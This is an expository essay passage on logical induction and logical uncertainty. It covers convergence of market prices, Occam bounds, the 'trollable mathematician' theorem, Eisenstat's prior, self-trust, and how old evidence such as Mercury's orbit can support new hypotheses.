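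But provability induction doesn't limit how long prices take to converge. For the prime-counting inequality with f(n) = n, the sentences are true for at least the first 10¹⁹ days and false from some later day onwards. Their prices must eventually approach 0, but provability induction allows them to be close to 1 until the first exception.

The final price of the universal sentence "PA never proves a contradiction" is below 1. This follows from the market's non-dogmatism, which means that a sentence's final price is above 0 if PA doesn't refute it and below 1 if PA doesn't prove it. Statisticians have a similar rule, which Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's law: a reasonable person assigns probability 0 only to logically false sentences and probability 1 only to logically true ones.

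The proof uses the trader from the comparison with Dutch books. This trader starts with $1 and buys another share each time the price halves, spending half its remaining money each time so that it never runs out. If the price kept falling towards 0, the trader's possible gains would be unlimited. To rule out a price that keeps rising towards 1, the trader buys shares in the negation instead.

The halving trader alone wouldn't keep the price very high. In the algorithm, the tenth trader on the list, with an allowance of $1, can't gain more than $6,144. If the halving trader is tenth, the price must stop falling by the time the trader owns about 6,144 shares, but by then the price could be as low as 10⁻¹⁸⁵⁰.

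Garrabrant and colleagues also prove more informative limits, which they call Occam bounds. Let κ be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given sentence, written in a code where no program is the beginning of another. For each logical inductor there is a positive constant C such that the final price is

- at least C × 2^(−κ) if PA doesn't refute the sentence;
- at most 1 − C × 2^(−κ) if PA doesn't prove it.

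A sentence that takes ten more bits to describe has a floor about a thousand times lower. The floors apply to false sentences too. If PA is consistent, "PA proves a contradiction" is false, but it has a relatively high floor because its description is short. The bounds let the market come closer to certainty about complicated true universal sentences that PA doesn't prove than about simple ones.

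The self-referring sentence ψ turns out differently here. Assume that everything PA proves is true. If the final price of ψ were 0, then ψ would be true, so PA wouldn't refute it and its final price would have to be above 0. The final price is therefore above 0 and ψ is false, so for some k the universal sentence "the price of ψ is at least 1/k on every day after day k" is true. This sentence has a final price above 0 because PA doesn't refute it. But its final price is also below 1, because it contradicts ψ, whose final price is above 0. A true universal sentence can therefore have a final price below 1 even when the market can check each of its instances.

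### Is the remaining doubt a defect?

Gaifman inductivity and non-dogmatism conflict even with unlimited computing power. If PA is consistent, the sentence expressing its consistency is true, universal and unprovable in PA. Inductivity requires that sentence's final probability to be 1, while non-dogmatism, read strictly, requires it to be below 1. Hutter and colleagues could satisfy both because their prior treats the named instances as the only ones, and their weaker form of non-dogmatism makes the same assumption. A market that learns from PA proofs has no basis for this assumption, because a PA proof never rules out exceptions among unnamed objects unless it proves the universal claim itself.

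Mathematicians also tend to stop short of certainty. Paseau describes them as close to certain of Goldbach's conjecture, and nobody needs a probability of exactly 1 to decide what to work on. A shortfall from 1 would be hard to object to if it were always tiny.

The logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee a tiny gap, however. We can see this by adding one more trader to the trading firm, with no budget limit. Each day it sells shares in "PA never proves a contradiction" if the price is above 1 cent, starting with small amounts just above that price and rising to a full share at 2 cents. Some plausible world always makes the sentence false, and in that world the trader gains more than a cent on each share sold. The market maker keeps the total gain of all traders below $1, and the original firm can lose at most $2, so the new trader can gain at most $3 in that world and therefore sell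 at most 300 shares. If the sentence is true, it loses less than 99 cents on each share, or less than $297 in all. The firm's total losses are still limited, so the proof that no efficient trader can exploit the market still works.

This market is a logical inductor, but its final price for PA's consistency is at most 1 cent, because the new trader would keep selling forever at any higher price. Meanwhile, for any f we choose, the price of the claim that there is no contradiction among proofs of up to f(n) characters approaches $1. Adding a trader that buys below 99 cents instead would, in the same way, make the final price for PA's consistency at least 99 cents. For universal sentences that PA can't prove, the final price depends heavily on which traders the firm includes and how it weights them, much as a Bayesian's opinion depends on her prior.

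The impossibility theorems explain only part of this. They show that a computable and coherent process must remain unsure of some true universal sentences, but not that it must be unsure of PA's consistency or that it may become nearly certain that PA is inconsistent. Those possibilities arise because the logical induction criterion evaluates traders only in worlds consistent with PA's theorems.

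A simple remedy for any single sentence is to add it to the axioms. Someone who already trusts PA, for example, can add PA's consistency and run a logical inductor for the stronger theory. The probability the inductor assigns to PA's consistency will then approach 1. But if the stronger theory is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, and the new inductor's probability for that statement will converge to a value below 1.

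## Whether it matters which theorems get proved

A Bayesian's final probabilities don't depend on the order in which she conditions on theorems, but someone who chooses which theorems she hears about can still manipulate those probabilities.

Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to A and to each of B₁, B₂ and B₃, and treats all four as independent. Someone then proves "A implies B₁". This rules out the cases in which A is true and B₁ is false, which had a quarter of her probability. A is left with 1/4 and "not A" still has 1/2, so the probability of A falls to 1/3. A proof of "A implies B₂" lowers it to 1/5, and a proof of "A implies B₃" lowers it to 1/9. Each implication halves the odds of A, so ten would lower its probability to 1 in 1,025. Implications from "not A" have the opposite effect. Three of them, proved after the first three implications from A, would bring the probability of A back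 to 1/2, and three more would raise it to 8/9.

These implications can all be theorems whether or not A is true. If B₁ is a theorem, then so are "A implies B₁" and "not A implies B₁". Someone who knows enough theorems that the reasoner doesn't know can therefore move her probability for A in either direction without telling her anything false. He only has to keep B₁ itself from her. Once she learns that B₁ is true, "A implies B₁" no longer affects her probability for A, because it adds no information.

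A real case has the same form. In 1997 four mathematicians proved that the generalized Riemann hypothesis, an unproved claim about how primes are distributed, implies that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. In 2013 Helfgott announced a proof that does not assume the hypothesis. A reasoner who had considered the two claims independent and conditioned on each result would have lost some confidence in the hypothesis in 1997 and regained it in 2013. It is hard to imagine a number theorist reacting this way. Number theorists often prove consequences of the hypothesis because they expect it to be true.

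A surprising consequence can still be a good reason to doubt an axiom. Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory, to show that a solid ball can be split into finitely many pieces that fit together into two balls, each the size of the original. Some people trust the axiom less after hearing this.

### Any computable prior can be manipulated

The example depends on treating the sentences as independent, but a more careful choice of prior doesn't remove the problem. Demski's post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* contains a theorem, which he credits mainly to Garrabrant, about any reasoner who meets three conditions:

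- a program can calculate her probabilities;
- her probabilities obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not";
- she doesn't give any theorem of PA a probability of 0.

For any sentence x that the reasoner gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1, someone can choose theorems of PA that bring the probability of x as close to 0 or to 1 as he likes when she conditions on them. Demski calls such a reasoner "trollable".

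The proof needs a theorem t that she considers at most 50% likely given x. If there were no such theorem, a program could answer "yes" to every sentence that she considers more than 50% likely given x, and "no" to all others. It would answer "yes" to every theorem, and "no" to every sentence that PA refutes, because the negation of a refuted sentence is a theorem.

No program can do this if PA is consistent. Gödel's technique gives a sentence S stating that the program answers "no" to S. If the program answers "yes", its calculation can be turned into a refutation of S in PA, so it should have answered "no". If it answers "no", its calculation can be turned into a proof of S in PA, so it should have answered "yes". So a suitable theorem t must exist.

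"x implies t" is also a theorem, because t is. Conditioning on it removes at least half the probability of x and none of the probability of "not x", so the odds of x fall by at least half. The reasoner's new probabilities still meet the three conditions, so the manipulator can repeat the process. To raise the probability of x, he does the same with "not x".

He can find t by going through the theorems of PA and calculating the reasoner's probabilities for each. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* argues that manipulation is fairly easy even for someone with less computing power, because he can also use theorems that reduce the odds of x by less than half. If each theorem reduces the odds by a tenth, seven of them together reduce the odds by more than half, and further theorems of this kind bring the odds as close to 0 as he likes.

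Conditioning on "PA proves t" instead of t doesn't help either. Demski had favoured this approach for a reasoner who believes that everything PA proves is true. Such a reasoner can't consider x more likely than "PA does not refute x". If she is unsure whether PA refutes x, a manipulator can make the probability of "PA does not refute x" as small as he likes, and the probability of x has to fall with it. Demski had used a logic of provability called GLS, and he wrote in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* that this result cast doubt on his assumptions.

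The method also works on sentences that PA will eventually settle, so the reasoner can be almost certain of a falsehood until the refutation arrives. This matters even if opinions about independent sentences hardly do, given that no proof will ever contradict those. Even if the reasoner eventually hears every theorem, its probabilities may not settle. For the version that uses provability, Demski shows how to insert extra theorems into any list so that some probabilities keep swinging between values near 0 and near 1.

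This can happen without anyone intending it. In the first example, suppose there are endlessly many sentences like B₁, and a coin toss decides whether the next theorem is an implication from A or from "not A". Each theorem then halves or doubles the odds of A. With probability 1, a sequence of random halvings and doublings rises above and falls below every level infinitely often, so the reasoner will repeatedly become almost certain of A and then almost certain of its negation. If the two kinds of theorem strictly alternate, her probability for A alternates between 1/2 and 1/3 forever. Demski was less worried about malicious informants than about mathematicians misleading themselves through their choice of which proofs to look for.

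### Taking account of who chose the theorem

Demski reports a colleague's diagnosis that the reasoner ignores where her information comes from. If someone shows us balls from a pit, what we should conclude about the colours in the pit depends on whether he picked the balls at random.

The same is true of implications. Suppose there are 100 sentences B₁ to B₁₀₀, each 50% likely and independent of A and of one another. The reasoner picks "A implies B₁₇" herself and asks whether it is true. The answer is certain to be yes if A is false and 50% likely to be yes if A is true. A "yes" should therefore lower her probability for A from 1/2 to 1/3.

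Suppose instead that a speaker has decided in advance to announce a true implication from A, and picks one at random. If A is false, all 100 implications are true, so he has a 1 in 100 chance of announcing "A implies B₁₇". If A is true, only about half of the implications are true. "A implies B₁₇" then has a 50% chance of being true, and if it is true, he has about a 1 in 50 chance of picking it. The chance that he announces it is again almost exactly 1 in 100. The announcement is no more likely if A is false than if it is true, so the reasoner should leave A at 1/2.

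Demski did not know how to model a source in general when he wrote about the colleague's suggestion. *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) presents a solution by Sam Eisenstat, which starts from Demski's random process for building a theory. The process draws sentences with fixed probabilities and discards any that contradict those it has kept. In Eisenstat's version, the process checks only for contradictions that a truth table can reveal, so a program can run it.

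Eisenstat's idea was to treat the list of kept sentences as the order in which theorems reach the reasoner. When t is the fifth theorem she hears, she conditions on "the fifth sentence on the list is t" rather than on "t is true", which in this model means that t appears somewhere on the list.

Let μ(S) be the chance that a single draw produces S. As long as the theorems heard so far don't settle S, the next draw has at least that chance of producing S, which would make S true. The probability of S therefore never falls below μ(S). The same argument for "not S" shows that it never rises above 1 − μ(not S). These limits hold whatever theorems someone chooses to announce.

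To see the effect on the first example, suppose each draw has a 20% chance of producing A and a 20% chance of producing "not A". B₁ and its negation have a 15% chance each, B₂ and its negation 7.5% each, and so on, halving each time. Implications and all other sentences are rare enough to ignore in the calculation.

After "A implies B₁" is announced, the process still has to settle A, and only four sentences matter: A, "not A", B₁ and "not B₁". Their chances add up to 70%. If A comes first, which has probability 20/70, A is true. If B₁ comes first, which has probability 15/70, A and "not A" are then equally likely. If either negation comes first, A is false. The probability of A is therefore 20/70 + ½ × 15/70, or about 39%.

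| Implications from A heard so far | Probability of A if she conditions on their truth | Probability of A if she conditions on their announcement |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% |
| B₁ | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| B₁ and B₂ | 20% | 34.6% |
| B₁, B₂ and B₃ | 11.1% | 32.5% |
| more and more of them | approaches 0 | approaches 30.5% |

Later implications have little effect because they concern rarer sentences. "Not B₁₀" could rule out A, but it will probably not come up before the process settles A directly. Other theorems might lower the probability of A further, but never below 20%.

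The probabilities also converge, even for a sentence that no announcement ever settles. Suppose ψ is such a sentence and μ(ψ) is one in a million. We can choose a finite set of sentences large enough that the sentences outside it have a total chance of less than one in 100 million on each draw. There is then at least a 99% chance that the process draws ψ, or settles it by drawing its negation or other sentences in the set, before it draws anything outside the set. Only finitely many combinations of truth values are possible within the set, so after some day the announcements rule out no more of them. Later theorems can then hardly change the probability of ψ. We can make the remaining effect as small as we like by making the set larger.

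This argument also shows that the final probabilities depend only on which theorems the reasoner eventually hears, not on their order. If she eventually hears every theorem of PA, her final probabilities are coherent over PA. Conditioning Eisenstat's prior on a fuller description of the evidence therefore meets the demand that conditioning on truth can't meet.

However, the protection is weak for most sentences. The sentences' chances of being drawn add up to 1, so at most 100 of them can have a chance of 1% or more per draw. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, which presents the result in drawings, points out that for any fixed margin, such as 1%, the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences can still swing across nearly the whole range. Even an actual conjecture, such as the twin prime conjecture, would have only a tiny chance of coming up in a single draw, because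 its statement in the language of PA is long. The probabilities converge, so the swings eventually die out, but not necessarily soon.

The prior also models the source of its theorems crudely. A reasoner who has just heard a thousand implications from A still expects the next theorem to be an ordinary random draw, and never concludes that someone is choosing them. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* considers adding other checks besides the truth table, such as one that rejects lists of theorems that conflict with the output of a trusted program. But in 2018 Demski still described logical induction as "the gold standard for logical uncertainty".

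### The order of theorems in a market

A logical inductor's prices converge whatever order the theorems come in, because a trader could profit without limit if the prices kept swinging forever. The theorems could even come from a program that reads each day's prices before choosing the next day's theorems. That program and the market's algorithm together still produce a computable list of theorems, which is all the algorithm requires.

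A manipulator could still cause many swings. The trader that bets against swings between 40 and 60 cents gains at least 10 cents each time, so if it is tenth on the trading firm's list, its limit of $6,144 allows more than 60,000 swings. The final price of an independent sentence may also depend on the order in which theorems are proved. For example, if a proof comes late, the budgeter may stop a trader that it wouldn't have stopped if the proof had come early. Eisenstat's prior has an advantage here, since its final probabilities don't depend on the order.

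Demski's theorem doesn't apply to the market because the market doesn't condition on the theorems it receives. If the sentences B₁, B₂ and so on regularly turn out to be theorems and an efficient rule can identify them in advance, their prices rise towards $1, and the implications then provide almost no evidence about A.

We can still calculate conditional prices. The price of φ given ψ on day n is Pₙ(φ and ψ)/Pₙ(ψ), or 1 if this ratio is above 1 or ψ has a price of 0. The cap of 1 is necessary because early prices can be absurd. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents on day 17 while ψ costs 1 cent, which would make the conditional probability 1,200%. They nevertheless prove that the sequence of prices conditional on ψ is a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom, a property they call closure under conditioning. This also holds if we condition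 on one more sentence each day, as long as a program can produce the list of sentences efficiently. We could therefore start with a market based only on pure logic, condition on more axioms of PA each day, and obtain a logical inductor for PA.

The reason is that traders can make bets that are called off if ψ is false. Suppose the price of φ conditional on ψ is 30 cents. A trader buys one share in "φ and ψ" and sells 0.3 of a share in ψ. The two trades cost nothing in total, because the conditional price is the ratio of the two prices. The trader gains 70 cents if φ and ψ are both true, loses 30 cents if only ψ is true, and breaks even if ψ is false. This is the same as buying φ at 30 cents in a market where ψ is assumed to be true. Any trader that could exploit the conditional prices could therefore use such bets to exploit the original ones.

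The prices conditional on ψ form one logical inductor for the larger theory, and a market that receives ψ as a theorem is another. The logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee that their prices agree on any particular day.

### Evidence that the reasoner can foresee

Bayes' rule has its own protection against predictable changes of mind. Before the reasoner heard about "A implies B₁", she gave it a probability of 75%. If it is true, A falls to 1/3. If it is false, then A must be true, so A rises to 1. The average is

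3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2,

which is what she started with. This calculation assumes that she would hear the answer either way. If the speaker announces only implications from A that are theorems, anyone who knows this can predict that her confidence will fall. She can't, because her probabilities contain no information about the speaker.

The corresponding theorem for markets is about a sentence's actual price on a later day. Garrabrant and colleagues state it using the market's expected value of a quantity X between 0 and 1. On day n, this is the average price of n sentences: "X is above 0", "X is above 1/n", and so on up to "X is above (n − 1)/n". For example, if these sentences cost $1, 90 cents, 50 cents and 20 cents on day 4, the expected value of X is 0.65. The estimate becomes finer as n grows.

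Now let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, and let f(n) be a day later than n, where f is a function that we can calculate within a suitable time limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that as n grows, the difference between

- the price of φₙ on day n, and
- the market's expected value, on day n, of the price of φₙ on day f(n)

approaches 0. They call this no expected net update. The market may expect its price to change, but for large n it can't expect a rise or a fall on average. If it gives a 50% chance that the price will be 80 cents next year and a 50% chance that it will be 60, the price now should be about 70.

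Evidence that the market can predict therefore affects prices before it arrives. Suppose that, for every sentence in the sequence, announcements by day f(n) reliably lower the price to about 10 cents. Once the market has learned this pattern, the price on day n must already be close to 10 cents, so the announcements no longer change it. A manipulator can't keep moving prices by a method that the market has learned to predict. The theorem doesn't rule out price changes that could be predicted only with more computing power than the market has.

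### One's own later opinion as evidence

Suppose a mathematician considers a conjecture unlikely, and someone who can see the future tells her that in ten years she will be 95% sure of it. She doesn't know which theorems will change her mind. Should she become confident now?

A reasoner who conditions on the truth of whatever theorems she hears has little reason to. Demski's theorem shows that a speaker could bring about that confidence whether or not the conjecture is true. For logical inductors, Garrabrant and colleagues prove a self-trust theorem, which roughly says that

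P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) is above p) is at least about p.

If a logical inductor's price for a sentence is going to be above 95 cents on some later day, then its price today, given that information, should be at least about 95 cents. The later price counts as evidence even when the proofs that will lead to it are unknown. Like the other theorems about the market, this one holds only in the limit, over efficiently computable sequences of sentences.

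The exact theorem is more cautious, because some sentences are about the later price. Let φ state that its own price on a certain later day will be below 50 cents. Given that the price will be 50 cents or more, φ is false, so a reasoner who trusted the later price completely would be making a mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by replacing the sharp condition "the later price is above p" with a weight that rises continuously from 0 to 1 over a narrow range of prices just above p. They prove that

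expected value of (truth of φ × weight) ≥ p × expected value of the weight,

up to an error that disappears as n grows. Here the truth of φ is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. If we tell the market that the later price of this φ will be exactly 50 cents, it gives φ a probability close to 0. If we tell it only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, its answer is about 50%.

The later price in these theorems is the one the market's program defines. If a hardware fault makes the computer display a different number, there is no reason to base the market's earlier prices on that number. Similarly, a mathematician may trust the beliefs she will hold after ten more years of study, but not those she would hold after ten years of taking a drug that changes her opinions at random.

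### Does every good reason take the form of a datum?

These results fit a view that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey called radical probabilism. He held that people can rationally change their beliefs without conditioning on something they have become certain of. For example, someone who glimpses a cloth in dim light may become 80% confident that it is red, even if she isn't certain of any sentence about her experience that she could condition on.

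Jeffrey's best-known rule covers cases like this. Suppose an experience changes the probability of A to c but doesn't affect how likely B is if A is true or if A is false. The new probability of B is then

c × P(B given A) + (1 − c) × P(B given not A).

A mathematician could use this rule after a quick test shows that a large number is very likely prime but doesn't prove it. But the order of such updates can affect the final probabilities. Suppose she gives 40% to A and B both being true, 40% to both being false, and 10% to each of the other two combinations. If she raises B to 60% and then A to 60%, B ends at about 62%. In the opposite order, B ends at 60% and A at about 62%. We can remove this dependence by specifying how strongly each piece of evidence favours its sentence, instead of the probability the sentence should have after the update. If each piece favours its sentence by 3 to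 2, both sentences end at about 66% in either order.

Jeffrey allowed changes in belief that follow no rule the reasoner could state in advance. The usual betting argument for conditioning doesn't exclude them, because it assumes that the bookie knows how the reasoner will change her mind. Someone who hasn't finished a calculation often can't say how the result will affect her beliefs, so it is unclear how a bookie with no better information could know.

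Demski has argued that logical induction is a detailed version of Jeffrey's view, although Jeffrey doesn't seem to have had mathematics in mind. On this view, rationality places few limits on any single change of opinion, but the whole sequence of opinions must converge and must not contain changes the reasoner could have expected. Conditioning doesn't guarantee convergence even for a coin. Suppose a Bayesian considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3, and starts with 50% for each. If the coin is fair, the numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often. Each time, she returns to 50%, and the next toss moves her to 67% for one hypothesis or the other.

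A Bayesian can reply that these failures come from a poor description of the evidence or from too few hypotheses. The coin example needs a third hypothesis. The woman who glimpsed the cloth could condition on having had a visual impression of red, and the mathematician could condition on the result of her quick test. Eisenstat's prior is the strongest support for this reply, because it restores convergence just by conditioning on "t came next" instead of "t is true".

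In principle, a Bayesian can represent any change of opinion as conditioning on an added event that stands for whatever caused the change. This explains very little about a logical inductor, whose new prices come from a calculation that balances the orders of many traders. Nobody had a probability for the outcome of that calculation beforehand. We would have to infer the new event's strength as evidence from the change in prices, so we couldn't use it to work out what the change should have been.

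Conditioning gives guidance only if the reasoner has probabilities for the fuller description before she receives the evidence. For the 1997 result on sums of three primes, she would need to know how likely number theorists were to look for a proof, find one and publish it, both if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true and if it is false. Eisenstat's fixed random draws are a poor substitute for that knowledge because number theorists don't choose their problems at random.

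## Whether facts already known can support a new hypothesis

Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, shifts slightly from one orbit to the next. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that the shift was larger than Newton's theory could explain. In 1915 Albert Einstein found that his new theory, general relativity, explained the excess, about 43 seconds of arc per century. Physicists still count Mercury's orbit among the strongest early evidence for the theory.

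The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that Bayes' rule seems to prevent known facts from supporting a new theory. Let T be general relativity and E the shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had been certain of E for decades, so P(E) was 1, and conditioning on E leaves P(T) unchanged. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

Mathematicians face this question too, since they often have the data before the hypothesis. The heuristic estimate for Goldbach's conjecture predicts that even numbers divisible by 3 have about twice as many splits into two primes as similar even numbers that aren't. Cantor's table of 1894 covers 96, which has seven splits, and 98, which has three. Someone who learns of the estimate and compares it with the table will probably trust the estimate more, even if she has known the table for years.

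Eells separated two puzzles in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990). The first is the historical question of why confidence in the theory rose when Einstein found the connection. The second is why E remains a reason to prefer T long afterwards, when everybody knows both E and the connection.

### Learning that the theory entails the evidence

Garber gave the best-known answer to the historical puzzle in 1983. He argued that Einstein, who already knew E, learned in 1915 that T entails E. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known this from the start, but a real one can be unsure of it and then condition on it.

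The ordinary conditional "if T then E" can't represent the discovery that T entails E, because it is true whenever E is, so anyone certain of E is already certain of it. Garber therefore adds "T entails E" to the language as a separate, indivisible sentence with a probability of its own. He requires only that if T and "T entails E" are both true, so is E.

Daniel Garber considered a language that includes sentences of the form "A entails B". He proved that coherent probabilities can leave all such sentences uncertain, apart from trivial ones. He also proved that, under infinitely many choices of probabilities, learning that a theory T entails evidence E makes T more likely even though E was already certain. This shows that old evidence can support a theory, but it doesn't establish when it should.

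Richard Jeffrey proposed a condition the same year. Suppose a physicist is certain of E, gives T a probability of 20%, and has not yet worked out what T implies about E.

| What T implies | T true | T false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T entails E | 12% | 18% | 30% |
| T entails "not E" | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| neither | 8% | 32% | 40% |

The 0 is there because E is certain, so a theory that entails "not E" must be false. When she finds that T entails E, she keeps only the first row, and the probability of T rises to 12/30, or 40%.

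T's gain depends on Jeffrey's assumption that learning only that T settles E one way or the other would not make T less likely. In the table, learning this leaves T at 12/60, still 20%. Ruling out "T entails 'not E'" then removes only cases in which T is false, so T must become more likely. But suppose the physicist thinks theories precise enough to settle E are usually wrong. We can represent this by moving 8 points of T's probability from the first row to the third, and 8 points of "T false" the other way. The totals stay the same, but learning that T entails E now lowers T from 20% to 13%.

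Jeffrey defended his assumption with the example of Isaac Newton, who counted it in favour of his theory of gravitation that it would have consequences for the tides, before he knew what they were. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, replies that this is a reason to work on a theory but not to believe it, since a theory that makes more predictions has more ways to be wrong. The philosopher John Earman noticed that if the two entailments are equally likely beforehand, as in the table, the assumption can't hold for any theory with a probability above 50%. Old evidence would then support only theories that the physicist initially doubted.

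### Is the entailment really the evidence?

Eells objected to treating "T entails E" as indivisible. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, calls the result of doing so "selective blindness". The reasoner must be certain of the tautology "if p and q, then p", but she may doubt that "r and s" entails "r", although the two have the same form. Any limited reasoner has to be blind to something, but this kind of blindness is a problem because it is unrelated to how hard the entailment is to find.

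Howson also thinks Garber's proposal identifies the wrong evidence. Physicists say that Mercury's orbit supports general relativity, but on Garber's account the support comes from a fact about logical entailment, which one can restate as a claim of arithmetic. Howson finds it bizarre that arithmetic should confirm a theory of gravity. His objection is much weaker for Goldbach's conjecture, because all the evidence there is arithmetical.

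Howson prefers to compare how strongly each theory leads us to expect E, setting aside our knowledge that E is true. If general relativity makes the shift certain and the shift has a 1 in 100 chance under its rival, the shift multiplies the odds of general relativity by 100, regardless of when anyone observed it. This solves both puzzles for Mercury, but it fails for mathematics. In Howson's theory, a statement has probability 1 given any statement that entails it. Every statement entails every theorem, so "98 has exactly three splits" has probability 1 whether or not the heuristic estimate is any good, and the odds never change.

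An earlier version of Howson's idea was to delete E from the reasoner's knowledge and ask how much she would learn by getting it back. Charles Chihara objected in 1987 that the rest of her knowledge may entail E, in which case deleting E alone achieves nothing. This always happens in arithmetic. Someone who forgets how many splits 98 has but remembers the axioms of PA can count them again in a minute. We would have to specify which calculations she forgets as well as which results.

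### Two repairs from 2015

Sprenger combines the two approaches. He asks about an imagined scientist who understands the theory but doesn't know all the observations and is an imperfect logician. Write R for "T entails E". Sprenger proves that R raises the probability of T, given E, if three conditions hold:

1. If T and R are true, E is certain.
2. If T is false, learning R makes no difference to the probability of E, which is above 0.
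3. If T is true but R is false, E is not too likely. The exact limit is the odds of R given T, divided by the odds of R given "not T".

His example for the second condition is Steven, whose employer has refused him leave for a ski trip. Steven says that if he went, he would buy a new winter jacket. Since we know he isn't going, we learn nothing from this about whether he will buy one.

Suppose the imagined scientist gives T a probability of 20% and R a probability of 50%, whether or not T is true. The limit in the third condition is then 1. She gives E a probability of 10% unless T and R are both true. Learning E alone would raise her probability for T to about 58%, because she thinks that T, if true, has a 50% chance of entailing E. Learning R as well would raise it to about 71%. This further increase depends on E being less than certain if T is true but does not entail it. The three conditions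 do not require Jeffrey's assumption that precise theories are no less likely to be true.

This is easier to apply to mathematics than Howson's proposal. We can ask how surprised a number theorist who had never seen Cantor's table would be to learn that 96 has more than twice as many splits as 98. But Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger’s “A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence”*, objects that the historical puzzle is about scientists who did know E. Einstein's confidence rose from its actual level in 1915, and the opinions of someone who didn't know about Mercury's orbit don't explain that rise.

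The other repair, by Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, replaces entailment with explanation. They consider two claims, that T explains E satisfactorily and that T's nearest competitor does. They show that if these claims meet four conditions, learning the first raises the probability of T, whether or not E is certain. Howson answers that if our background knowledge fixes what counts as a satisfactory explanation, it also settles whether T provides one, so a coherent reasoner can't be unsure of it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* judges both repairs "either unsound or under-motivated".

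In *On the Origins of Old Evidence* (2019), Eva and Hartmann propose instead that a hypothesis gains support when we become more confident that it is the only way to account for the known facts. The reverse happens with the prime-counting inequality. Once a mathematician learns why li(x) tends to overestimate the number of primes up to x, she has another explanation for the successful checks, and the same checks support the universal claim much less than before.

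### What a market does with old data

Garrabrant and colleagues use Mercury's orbit to introduce an open problem at the end of their 2016 paper. An ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis from the start, so she never invents a new one and finds that it explains an old anomaly, as Einstein did. They claim that logical inductors solve this problem in a "weak sense", because the inductors get better over time at recognizing patterns in data they have already seen and using them in new models. A strong solution would have to explain how to generate new theories, which logical inductors do only by trying every polynomial-time method in turn. The paper gives no theorem for the claim about old data, and it is not obvious from the algorithm how old data could help a new trader.

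Suppose the market priced each sentence in a family at 50 cents, and the deductive process has settled 39 of them by the time the fortieth trader joins. This trader's rule gets all 39 right. A Bayesian who started with odds of 1 to 2⁴⁰ for the rule against the hypothesis that the sentences are like coin tosses would have doubled those odds 39 times, to 1 to 2. The trading firm gives the trader no credit for the rule's success, because the budgeter counts only trades made since the trader joined. The trader's copy with a $1 allowance has a weight of 2⁻⁴¹, the same as if the rule had been wrong every time.

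The trader then has to gain influence by betting correctly on new sentences. If their price stays at 50 cents and each is settled before the next, the trader can nearly double its money each time. At that rate, its weighted holdings would grow to roughly 25 cents after about 39 more correct predictions.

Old data can still affect prices if a trader's program examines sentences that the deductive process has already settled before deciding what to buy. Suppose the tenth trader on the list tests a few more rules on these sentences each day and bets on the simplest one that fits. When it reaches the fortieth trader's rule, it can immediately bet everything it has won using earlier rules. The 39 old results then move prices on the first day. The size of the move depends on how well rules that fitted old data have predicted new data before, since that record determines how much money the tenth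 trader has.

This gives the "weak sense" a definite meaning. If testing rules on old data keeps producing good predictions, the tenth trader would make unlimited profits from a market that ignored such tests, so no logical inductor can ignore them forever. The support for a new rule comes from the testing method's success across many rules. If no established trader has tested a newcomer's rule, the newcomer gets no credit for how well the rule fits old data.

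### Crediting late traders directly

We could change the algorithm to reward a new trader for its rule's past success. On the day trader k joins, the firm calculates what it would have gained at the old prices. The firm then adds a copy of the trader with weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ and an allowance equal to those gains, up to 2^(k/2) dollars. Together, the copies can lose at most about $1.21, so the proof that no efficient trader exploits the market still works. The fortieth trader could enter with about a million dollars before weighting, so it would need about 20 fewer correct predictions than the original 39. The logical induction criterion therefore permits credit for old evidence but doesn't require it, since the original algorithm meets the criterion without giving any.

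It is easy to get such credit by cheating, since a program can simply contain the 39 answers. Even without cheating, someone who tries 1,000 unrelated rules on ten coin-like sentences will find about one that fits all ten by luck. Sprenger makes a similar distinction for scientific theories. If someone designed a theory T to explain a fact E, anyone who knows E was already certain that T would entail it, so finding the entailment adds nothing. The more surprising the entailment, the more it supports T. Mertens already had his table when he proposed his conjecture, so the conjecture's agreement with the table was no surprise.

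Solomonoff's predictor uses its prior to penalize programs that fit known facts by storing them. Each extra bit halves a program's prior probability, so storing an answer helps a program only if the probability it gives to the data more than doubles for each bit added. Scientists can't measure the complexity of their theories this exactly, which may be why they value successful predictions above explanations of what they already knew.

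An informal proposal on a discussion forum is to let the traders set the discount. It is modeled on how a dealer in a financial market sets prices when she suspects that some customers know more than she does. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $1 or nothing, and a fifth of her customers know which. The rest buy or sell at random. The chance that the share is worth $1 is then 60% if a customer wants to buy and 40% if he wants to sell, so she should charge at least 60 cents and pay no more than 40. The gap protects her from the informed customers. Similarly, traders who knew that a newcomer had seen the old results before choosing its rule could demand better terms before betting against it, or give its past record less weight.

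Little of this exists outside the analogy. A trader in logical induction sees prices but not who placed which orders, and it can find out only by recomputing the market, which usually takes far too long. The market maker also buys and sells at a single price, so there is no gap to widen. The proposal has a further problem because it calculates the newcomer's gains at the recorded prices. If the newcomer had really been trading from the start, its orders would have changed those prices, and other traders would have won and lost different amounts. If a thousand newcomers all use the same rule, each gets full credit for profits that they would have had to share. Rerunning the whole market with the newcomers included would avoid the error but take a great deal of computation, and the proposal has no algorithm for doing so and no proof that the resulting prices would meet the criterion.

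### Old facts in a heuristic argument

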